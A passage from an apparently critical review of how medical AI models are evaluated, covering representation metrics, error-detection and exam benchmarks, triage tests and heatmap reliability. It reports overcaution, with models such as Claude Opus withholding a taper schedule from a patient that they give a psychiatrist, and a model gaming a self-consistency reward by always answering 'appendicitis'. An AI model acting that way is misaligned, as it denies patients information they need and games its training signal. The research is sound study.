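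- **Trustworthiness** falls when patients who are close together in the representation were far apart in the original data.
- **Neighbour preservation** is the share of each patient's nearest neighbours who are still among the nearest afterwards. If four of a patient's ten neighbours remain, that patient scores 0.4.
- **Distance error** is the average squared difference between the original distances and the new ones.
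- **Shepard correlation** measures whether the distances keep the same rank order.

For representations with more numbers than the record, a different set of four measures covers whether neighbours stay close and whether the extra numbers add anything new. In both cases, the researchers put the measures on a common scale and take a weighted average:

score = *w*₁*M*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂ + *w*₃*M*₃ + *w*₄*M*₄

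The weights add up to 1. For each dataset, a search algorithm searches for the weights that give the highest average score, with a penalty for relying too heavily on one measure.

This way of choosing weights can hide the distortions that the score is supposed to reveal. If a dataset's representations score 0.9 for preserving neighbours and 0.3 for preserving distances, equal weights give 0.6. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.78 for the same representations. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues take a large weight to mean that a property is important in that dataset, but it may only mean that the representations already preserved that property well. Reporting the four measures separately would avoid the problem.

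They tested 11 methods on four public sets of blood counts: a general set of 30,000 records, 377 records from COVID-19 patients, 500 from Iraqi hospitals and 364 from a British cohort. No method was best on all four. On the Iraqi data, a neural network called TransTab scored over 125% higher than principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, but on the largest dataset principal component analysis scored about 40% higher than TransTab. Scores were generally highest when each record was represented by 16 to 32 numbers.

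The paper also states that representations with similar predictive performance differed substantially in correspondence. Its experiments can't support this, because the researchers removed all outcome labels and didn't measure predictive performance. The paper leaves the link between correspondence and clinical results to future work. The experiments do show that the methods differ in how well they preserve the original distances.

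Even a high score wouldn't guarantee that the representation keeps the two anaemias separate. The largest dataset has 24 measurements per patient, and only a few reflect red cell size, so a representation could lose that difference and still preserve most distances. A hospital that knows which distinction it needs can check directly by taking patients with confirmed diagnoses and counting how often their nearest neighbours in the representation have the same type of anaemia.

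### When does a lost distinction matter?

A model built to predict readmission arguably need not separate types of anaemia. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues agree that losing such distinctions is a natural result of training for one purpose. If a hospital uses only the readmission estimate, and that estimate is sound, merging the types does no harm. Ignoring irrelevant differences may also help the model learn from few patients.

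The loss matters when someone uses the representation for another purpose, such as finding similar patients, selecting a group for research or training a small classifier for a different diagnosis. If two patients have identical representations, no classifier that receives only the representation can tell them apart. Retraining the whole network might recover the difference, because the original record still contains the cell size.

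Clinicians can put a model to a new use without realizing it. Suppose developers train a model only to separate healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease, and it gives someone a 0.6 probability of having the disease. A clinician may take that as a sign of how far the disease has progressed, but the training didn't require the probabilities to rise with severity.

### Do patients with mild impairment fall in between?

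To test for this, a researcher can train a model on the two extremes and then apply it to people in between. In *PANDA*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained networks on MRI scans from 844 people who were either healthy or had Alzheimer's. They then tested the networks on 147 other people, who had mild cognitive impairment at one of three stages. If the predicted probability of Alzheimer's follows severity, the median should rise at every stage.

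They compared a network trained on MRI alone with one also trained to move each scan's representation towards a fixed target for its diagnosis. They calculated these targets from cognitive tests, PET scans and handwriting measurements. Once trained, both networks need only an MRI scan. The table gives the median probability of Alzheimer's in each group.

| Group | People | MRI alone | With extra guidance |
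|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 129 | 0.297 | 0.027 |
| Early mild impairment | 49 | 0.346 | 0.125 |
| Mild impairment | 79 | 0.573 | 0.436 |
| Late mild impairment | 19 | 0.597 | 0.462 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 48 | 0.573 | 0.720 |

The MRI-only network did not put the medians in the right order, because its median for Alzheimer's was no higher than its median for the middle stage of impairment. The guided network had all five medians in the right order, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If the three impaired groups fall between the two extremes, they have a one in six chance of being in the right order by luck.

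The differences between individual stages are also less clear than the medians suggest. A test of whether late-stage patients scored higher than middle-stage ones gave *p* = 0.68 for the guided network. In a one-sided test, a value above 0.5 means that late-stage patients tended, if anything, to score slightly lower. Across all three stages, the difference was significant for the MRI-only network (*p* = 0.002) but not for the guided one (*p* = 0.06). Bhat and colleagues accordingly don't claim that their model separates the stages.

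Scanner differences also complicate the result. About 40% of the Alzheimer's scans came from older 1.5-tesla machines, compared with 21% of the healthy ones, so a network can use signs of an older scanner as a shortcut. The MRI-only network wrongly flagged 52% of healthy people scanned at 1.5 tesla and 14% of those scanned at 3 tesla. Guidance reduced these figures to 27% and 8%, but a large gap remained. The scans of people with mild impairment came from the same mix of machines, and the order test pooled them all. If older scanners were more common at later stages, the medians could rise partly for that reason. Repeating the test separately for each field strength would check this.

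The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of guidance on severity, because the guided network was better at the original task (AUC 0.868 versus 0.789). A different MRI-only network in the same paper reached 0.881 without guidance. Applying the order test to that network would help show whether guidance is needed or a more accurate network is enough.

### The same note with and without an error

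A model must preserve the distinctions its task is to detect, even if it need not preserve every other one. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) studies language models that check clinical notes for mistakes. Benchmark developers create such mistakes by changing one sentence in a correct note, for example to name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. The model reads the original and the changed note separately and reports whether each contains an error.

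The **both-correct rate** is the share of pairs in which the model flags the note with the error and clears the correct one. It exposes response bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the note contains. In the table, the first two rows are imaginary programs, and the other rows show averages for three real models over four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese.

| Model | Errors flagged | Correct notes cleared | Balanced accuracy | Both notes right |
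|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports an error | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 50.7% | 4.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 60.4% | 28.0% |

A program that flags every note would look perfect to a developer who checked only notes with errors. On a test where half the notes contain errors, its F1 score would be 0.67, because it would find every error and half of its alarms would be right. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

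Balanced accuracy would already have exposed these models. The pairs add information about whether a model responds to the sentence that changed. Imagine a model that flags both notes whenever the patient has pneumonia and clears both otherwise. If half the patients have pneumonia, it flags half the errors and clears half the correct notes, just like the coin, but it never gets both notes in a pair right. If a model's two answers were unrelated, we would expect

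both-correct rate = share of errors flagged × share of correct notes cleared

The real rate was lower than this for all 15 models on all four sets, by about a quarter on average. The models' answers evidently depended partly on what the two notes had in common.

Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below the 25% expected from coin flips. A model can score that low by often giving both notes in a pair the same answer, so Zhang and Beheshti go too far in concluding that most of the models can't tell a note with an error from its correct version at all. The share of errors flagged minus the share of correct notes flagged equals the share of pairs the model got right minus the share it got backwards. For MedGemma 27B, this difference is 61.2 − 44.0, or about 17 points. It got 23% of pairs right, so it got roughly 6% backwards. When it gave the two notes different answers,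 it was right about four times in five, compared with half the time for coin flips. Gemma 3-4B got 4.6% of pairs right and, by the same calculation, about 3% backwards, which is much closer to guessing.

MedGemma 27B therefore detects something about the errors, but it gives both notes in a pair the same answer about 70% of the time. That is still a serious fault in practice, because a clinic has only one version of each note and needs a correct answer for it.

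The models seem to notice the changed sentence but misjudge it. On the English set above, when a model flagged both notes, the evidence it quoted from the incorrect one included the wrong sentence about 70% of the time, compared with 13% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of these pairs, the model also quoted the corresponding sentence from the correct note. However, models may simply tend to quote the names of diseases and drugs.

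A model's bias also changed with the language and the instructions. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Part of that difference is justified, because 50% of the Chinese notes and 64% of the Japanese ones contained errors. Telling the models to prefer "no error" when in doubt made some of them clear too many notes. At least 13 of the 15 models stayed below 25% with either set of instructions.

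The 15 open-weight models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the results don't indicate how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. The one proprietary model in the study, GPT-5 mini, got both notes right in 42% of pairs on the English set, compared with 24% for the best open-weight model. All the errors replaced one statement with another, so benchmark developers would need pairs in which one note leaves out an allergy or test result to test whether a model notices that it is missing.

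## How well do test scores predict results with real patients and clinicians?

Many tests of medical language models take their questions from licensing exams. MedQA, one of the most widely used, draws on the exams doctors must pass to practise in the United States. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a list of answers. The paragraph contains everything needed to choose one, so the model never has to work out what to ask. No one has to understand the model's answer or act on it.

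### Construct and predictive validity

Psychologists can't measure depression directly, so they use questionnaires and have long had to show that the scores reflect it. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, apply the same approach to medical benchmarks. **Predictive validity** is how well a test's scores predict a later result that matters, such as future suicide attempts for a depression questionnaire. It is one kind of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), but it isn't enough by itself. A questionnaire that asked only about sleep and appetite might predict depression fairly well and still leave out low mood.

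The result that matters for MedQA is how well a model does with real patients whose care requires the same knowledge. To measure this, Alaa and colleagues took the correct answer to each question, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten notes in a hospital's records where a doctor had written it in the assessment and plan. The models had to reach the same decision for these patients without answer choices.

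| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases, MedQA question right | Hospital cases, MedQA question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
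| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

The paper doesn't give the last column, but it follows from the others:

*h* = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Here *m* is the model's accuracy on MedQA, *h* is its accuracy on all hospital cases, *a* is its accuracy on cases whose matching question it got right, and *b* is its accuracy on cases whose matching question it got wrong.

Alaa and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on real cases whose test question it had answered correctly with its accuracy on all cases. They found little difference and concluded that a correct answer doesn't strongly predict success with real cases. But the second group includes the first, which shrinks the difference. Correct answers look more predictive when the first group is compared with only the remaining cases. For five of the seven models, accuracy was 17 to 36 points higher on cases whose question the model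 had answered correctly than on the rest.

MedQA was much worse at ranking the models. Llama 3 had the second-lowest exam score and the highest hospital score. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two scores is about zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, but excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation only to about 0.1. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, but these results suggest that MedQA can show which topics a model knows without helping a hospital choose between models.

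The drop in accuracy from exam questions to hospital cases reflects differences between the tests as well as any gaps in knowledge. The hospital cases had no answer options, and accuracy on MedQA fell when the researchers added more options. The hospital notes also contained many more medical concepts than the exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. A model that named a different but equally good drug would presumably have been marked wrong.

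### A correlation of 0.59

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, looked for the same relationship in many more models. They collected 702 results for 85 language models from 168 studies of clinical tasks and compared the models' ranking on each task with their ranking on standard benchmarks. MedQA had the highest rank correlation with clinical performance, 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

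Kendall's tau, a second measure in the paper, is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For MedQA it was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, about 76% of pairs were in the same order and 24% were reversed. A hospital that chose between two models by their MedQA scores would pick the worse one for its task about a quarter of the time.

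The 0.59 correlation may overstate how well MedQA predicts work with patients, because many of the "clinical" results also came from tests. Two-thirds came from multiple-choice questions, and 39% used material from quizzes or board exams. MedQA's correlation was higher for the board exams than for clinical vignettes (short written cases) or questions that patients commonly ask. It was also weaker for communicating with patients, managing their overall care and extracting information from records. Other features of the study could have lowered the correlation, since the average task compared fewer than four models and Kim and Yoon had to estimate the 42% of medical benchmark scores that were unpublished.

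Some of MedQA's predictive power probably has little to do with medicine. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, and scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52. Generally better models tend to do better on all of these tasks, so a benchmark can predict clinical results without testing clinical skill.

General ability may predict safety less well. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises the NOHARM benchmark, which tested 31 models on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and the models' safety correlated only moderately with their scores on existing benchmarks.

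### What happens when members of the public ask?

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of language models with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked.

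Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them.

heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* attributes the disappointing results to failed collaboration between people and models. That fits the results for naming a condition. With the full scenario, the models missed about 5%, and roughly another 60 points disappeared once a person was involved. The person may have left out a symptom, or the model may have named the right condition among several and the person chose another.

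The proportions are reversed for the choice of care. The models were wrong about 44% of the time even with the full scenario, and adding a person raised the error rate by about 12 points, so most of the failure was in medical judgement. Neither an exam score that counts only diagnoses nor a test of conversation alone would measure that failure.

The division between conversation and medical skill isn't exact, because good doctors know which questions to ask. If a patient doesn't mention a stiff neck and the model doesn't ask about it, the error is a failure of both. The participants were also acting out scenarios instead of describing their own symptoms, and the models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

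### Does the model tell patients what it tells doctors?

Exam questions are usually worded as if one professional were asking another, so a model could answer them all correctly and still withhold the same information from a patient. Gringras (2026) tested for this in *IatroBench* by writing matched pairs of cases, one a patient's question and the other a doctor's request.

A patient has taken 6 milligrams of alprazolam, a sedative, every day for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and the pills will run out in ten days. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a tapering schedule in all five runs when the patient asked for one, but gave a schedule in all five runs when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation.

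Gringras used a scale from 0 to 4 to score the harm caused by leaving information out. Across 22 pairs of cases and five models, the average was 0.38 higher for patients than for doctors. In eight pairs, Gringras also checked for specific actions that a good answer should include. For actions likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving a taper schedule, the models scored 69% with patients and 82% with doctors. For other actions, the scores were nearly the same (71% and 73%). This suggests that models sometimes withhold information they have, but with only eight pairs, the difference between the two kinds of action could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

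The choice of judge affects which model looks worst. Claude Opus, the main judge, scored its own answers as well and gave itself the largest gap, 0.65. A separate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, put Opus's gap at only 0.06 and the average at 0.22, mostly because of Llama 4. Two physicians agreed with Gemini about as closely as they agreed with each other, or more closely. With two other models as judges, the average gaps were 0.16 and 0.07, and neither was clearly different from zero.

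Besides changing who was asking, the doctors' versions of the cases used clinical language, implied that a professional would supervise the treatment, and altered at least one clinical detail. In the alprazolam case, refusing the patient is not clearly wrong, since ten days is too short for a safe taper. Opus also told the patient that stopping suddenly was dangerous and suggested several ways to get an emergency prescription. Even so, a developer who tested the model only with the doctor's version would not learn how it responds to patients.

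### Difficult cases from real practice

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 cases from real practice, mostly in orthopaedics. They compared the answers with what happened to each patient, including the findings at surgery. A surgeon graded every answer, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. The systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations (21%). The best two each passed 8 of the 32 cases, and all seven failed the same 11.

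In one multiple-choice case, the patient's history conflicted with the image. All seven systems chose the correct option, but graders failed three of them for misreading the image. The pass rate for this case was therefore 57% in ClinEdge, but would have been 100% on an exam that graded only the chosen option. In other cases, systems often found one abnormality and stopped looking. On a film with two fractures, only two systems identified both.

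Six scenarios appeared both as multiple-choice questions and as open questions. The verdict changed with the format in 16 of 42 comparisons, with systems sometimes doing better on the multiple-choice version and sometimes on the open one. The listed options could alert a system to an injury it had missed, and a system could pass an open question by mentioning every reasonable plan without committing to one.

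Sharma and colleagues chose each case because it contained something they expected to defeat pattern matching, so the 21% is not an estimate of how often these systems fail in ordinary care. The test also doesn't show whether doctors would have done better, because no physicians took it.

All seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, but this is also weaker evidence of common blind spots than it seems. If each system had failed 79% of cases independently, we would expect about six shared failures, and some of the excess would arise because some cases are harder than others. The stronger evidence is that most systems chose the same wrong option in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, which gives clinicians a good reason not to treat agreement between two systems as an independent second opinion. No system expressed doubt in any case it failed.

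### Comparisons that favour AI

AI did better than physicians in other studies, sometimes by a wide margin. In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* that avoids one of the main weaknesses of exam questions by requiring both its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of physicians to ask for information and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult references. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

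*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight more comparisons, including four from 2026. Brodeur and colleagues asked for second opinions on real emergency cases. Ferber and colleagues had AI agents work through patients' emergency records. Saab and colleagues used actors as patients in text consultations that included images and documents. Liévin and colleagues also used actors, in a series of visits.

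| Study | Task | Physicians | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | Diagnose very hard published cases | 36% | 83% |
| Microsoft AI | Diagnose typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Exact or near diagnosis, 76 emergency cases | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| Ferber and colleagues | Diagnosis, 311 emergency records | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| Saab and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among the first three | 68% | 80% |
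| Liévin and colleagues | Appropriate plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

The AI came out ahead in every row, across different models, tasks and research teams. This is strong evidence that leading models can outperform generalist physicians on written cases, including those with no list of answers to choose from. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one case from the study by Brodeur and colleagues in which the model correctly suggested, based on a patient's records, that lupus, an autoimmune disease, was causing the illness.

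The size of the advantage depends on who the physicians were and what they had to work with. According to Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), a Korean news report on the Microsoft study, physicians without references diagnosed only 22% of the hard cases, so access to textbooks and web searches added 14 points. The report also cites an objection by the technology site *TechCrunch* that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas a hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team. Liévin and colleagues had doctors consult by text chat, which was unfamiliar to them. The smallest comparison had 76 cases, so scores of 67.1% and 55.3% mean 51 and 42 correct diagnoses, a difference of nine.

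The AI's own score also doesn't predict how well a doctor will do with its help. Three randomised studies in the same list tested doctors with and without an AI model, and the model alone:

| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

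Doctors gained 2 of the 18 points that separated them from the model in the first study, 7 of 8 in the second, and about half of 15 in the third. A hospital could not have predicted any of these gains from the score in the last column alone.

### Unfamiliar formats can hide what a model knows

A low score can be misleading too. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied small models on a benchmark of real hospital cases, in which a model receives a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports and must name the diagnosis. They thought that some models were failing because they didn't know how to handle the task, and tested this in two steps:

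1. Train the model on a single case with the correct answer, so that it learns the format.
2. Let it answer the benchmark's cases many times, and reward it for agreeing with its own most common answer.

The second step uses no correct answers, so it can't directly teach the model any diagnoses. The accuracy of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, still rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached about the same accuracy as human doctors. The first step was essential. Without it, one model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because giving the same answer every time earned the full reward.

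The training used the same cases as the test, which could exaggerate the improvement. Wang and Heckel checked for this on a mathematics benchmark and found almost the same accuracy on questions they had kept out of training. A hospital that installs MedGemma as released can expect accuracy closer to 69% on such cases, while the 86% is relevant if it can adapt the model first. Both figures apply only when someone has already collected all the information.

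### The dispute over under-triage

Questions about format became a public dispute in 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how urgently the service told people to seek care, using 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. The service under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

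The prompts told the service to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and not to ask questions. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team, who replied that when OpenAI repeated the test and let the model respond naturally, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the cases that had seemed concerning. This shows that the original format suppressed a normal part of the model's behaviour, but not that its advice after those questions would have been right.

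In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests on other leading models. In their first study, using cases they had created, requiring the models to answer with a letter seemed to cause the errors. For a patient with asthma, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency letter in 0 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. For GPT-5.2, the count rose from 4 to 25. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

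The result reversed in their second study, which used the 60 original cases. The table shows averages for six models. The emergency column covers the only four cases in which D was the single correct answer.

| Message | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer rules removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
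| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

When the models answered in free text, they under-triaged about as many emergencies as in the original study. The AI judges gave all of those answers a C, meaning care within 24 to 48 hours, but the advice was usually more urgent. For a possible case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges had to reduce this plan to one letter and often chose C. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered both safe.

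Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores performance. They also point out that new answers were generated for each format, so real changes in the advice could explain part of the difference between the rows.

The critics are right that 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It comes from 64 answers to four cases, covering two diagnoses. Under-triage occurred in 28 of the 32 answers about asthma but only 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis. Repeating each case in 16 versions adds little evidence about other emergencies. The asthma label is also open to question, because the reviewing physician didn't agree that the patient, who could speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department immediately.

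But the evidence doesn't show that the chatbots are safe either. They scored badly in every format on the asthma case described only by its symptoms, which is a dangerous error if the original label is right. On the original prompts, Claude Opus recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 versions of this case and 9 of 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case without test results, so details that shouldn't matter may have changed its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. They propose a test in which the model can ask questions and receive prewritten answers, so researchers could score its final advice.

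### From written cases to patients' health

None of the comparisons in the tables above measured whether patients got better. Even the studies of real emergency cases used records of patients whom doctors had already treated, so the AI's answers couldn't affect anyone's care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about the *Science* study, which was a simulation.

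A large gain in diagnostic accuracy can lead to a much smaller change in treatment. Suppose an AI system would correctly diagnose 800 of 1,000 emergency patients and doctors alone would diagnose 470, as in Microsoft's typical cases. If the AI is right about every patient the doctors diagnose correctly, it could help with 330 more. If doctors accept its suggestion for 40% of those 330, 132 get a better diagnosis. If half of the 132 would have received the same treatment anyway, treatment changes for 66. If the AI is wrong about some patients the doctors would have diagnosed correctly, doctors might accept those suggestions too, which would reduce the benefit further.

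Evidence from clinics in Kenya suggests that clinicians can choose badly among an AI tool's recommendations even when the tool scores well overall. Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 primary-care visits in which clinicians used an AI support tool. Its recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested changes to their notes, and when they did act on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones.

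To measure an AI's effect on health, researchers would have to randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without it, then compare results such as missed diagnoses, complications and deaths. Microsoft has arranged a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study will test MAI-DxO with patients in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital.

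## How far can heatmaps, probes and written explanations be trusted to reveal a failure?

A clinical trial can show that a model fails to help patients, but not why. To find the reason, researchers look for evidence of how the model reached its answers. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that influenced an answer, probes test what information the model's internal representations hold, and language models can write out their reasoning. All of this evidence can look convincing even when the answer is wrong.

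### How heatmaps work

Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, uses the last layer of an image network, which divides the image into a coarse grid. In one of the chest X-ray networks tested by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the grid had 10 × 10 cells. Each cell held 1,024 numbers, one for each visual pattern that the network had learned to detect. Grad-CAM works as follows:

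1. Calculate how much the score for a finding, such as pneumonia, would change if each pattern became slightly stronger.
2. In each cell, multiply the strength of every pattern by that amount and add up the results.
3. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid over the image as colours.

In this network, the 100 totals from the second step add up to the score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence for an answer came from but does not provide an independent check on that answer, so a confident false alarm also produces a strong map.

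SHAP divides the credit for an answer among the parts of the input. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability of pneumonia with two image regions hidden, 30% with only region A visible, 10% with only region B visible and 50% with both visible. Region A adds 20 percentage points if we reveal it first and 40 if we reveal it second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Region B's SHAP value is 10. Real images have too many parts for software to try every order, so it estimates these averages.

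### Does the map depend on the model?

A heatmap can't reveal a fault in a model if it would look the same for any model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. One replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels. In both cases the map should change substantially.

Grad-CAM passed, but two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the numbers behind the map had changed. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to check it. *Investigating sanity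 checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a version of SHAP also responds to random weights.

A heatmap method that fails the test is unsuitable for finding faults, and one that passes may still highlight the wrong area, because passing shows only that the method depends on the model in some way.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. A heatmap scored a hit if its strongest point fell inside the area other radiologists outlined. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate averaged 29% lower than the radiologists', and was 66% lower for lung lesions.

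The network detected support devices, such as tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's hit rate for them was only 0.357. The network may have recognised these patients by something other than the device, or it may have used the device while the map highlighted the wrong area. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which, so a map that highlights the wrong area is a reason to investigate but not proof of a shortcut.

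### Heatmaps at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can warn of individual errors. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. For each flag, the researchers calculated

enrichment = share of the heatmap inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

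If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heatmap, the enrichment is 1.5. The convolutional network's enrichment was typically about 1.6, whether the flag was correct or false.

The table shows how well enrichment separated that network's correct flags from its false ones, compared with the network's own confidence (how far its output was above the threshold).

| Test hospital | AUC of confidence | AUC of heatmap enrichment |
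|---|---|---|
| NIH, same source as training | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |

In Hanoi the maps contained some information, but using it as a warning still made error detection worse. When two flags had similar confidence, the one with the more concentrated map was slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but more likely to be right in Hanoi. An error detector that combined confidence with map concentration and was tuned at NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used only confidence. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital.

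Confidence was more useful than enrichment for filtering out false alarms, but far from sufficient. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi flags reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%.

These maps had all passed the random-weights test. However, enrichment only detects a map that highlights areas outside the chest. A radiologist who compares the map with a visible lesion might catch more errors, but the study did not test this.

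### Why a map on the right organ can hide a shortcut

A heatmap shows where in an image a network found its evidence, but not which feature it used there. If a patient with a collapsed lung has a chest tube, a network that detects the tube will produce a map on the correct side of the chest, much like one that detects the collapse. In the network described above, each Grad-CAM cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 320-pixel image, so the tube and the edge of the lung can fall in the same cell. Scanner noise or a tissue stain covers the entire organ, so a map of either can also look anatomically sensible.

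Researchers sometimes read too much into heatmaps. Rahman and Bagci produced a Grad-CAM map for one dental X-ray from each of their four classes and concluded that the network relied on clinically meaningful regions instead of artefacts. The maps for the crown and the root filling highlighted the treated area. The map for the decayed tooth highlighted the whole tooth, which doesn't show that the network had found the decay. Four images are also too few to establish how the network behaves across 5,300.

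Geethapriya and Pattabiraman used SHAP in their ADHD study and found that electrodes at the front and centre of the head contributed most to the network's output, in line with earlier research on the condition. They present this match as a check of plausibility, not of cause. Blinks and eye movements also produce strong signals at the front of the head, so a network that detected those could produce a similar map.

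A better check is to alter the highlighted region, for example by digitally removing the tube, and see whether the answer changes. The replacement has to look realistic. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that filling regions with a fixed value can distort the results. The model may be reacting to the unfamiliar patch rather than to the missing evidence.

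Another option is to build the explanation into the network. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies small patches of a chest X-ray separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is known exactly. Its AUC over ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a standard network. But if one patch contains both a tube and a collapsed lung, the patch's contribution doesn't show which of them influenced the result.

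### Information that a model holds but may not use

A probe is trained directly on a model's representation. Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for disease and one for hospital, and the classifier gives them weights of 1 and 0. A linear probe can read the hospital perfectly, but changing the hospital would not change the diagnosis. If the weights were 1 and 0.5, changing the hospital would change the diagnosis. The probe gives the same result in both cases because that result doesn't depend on the classifier's weights.

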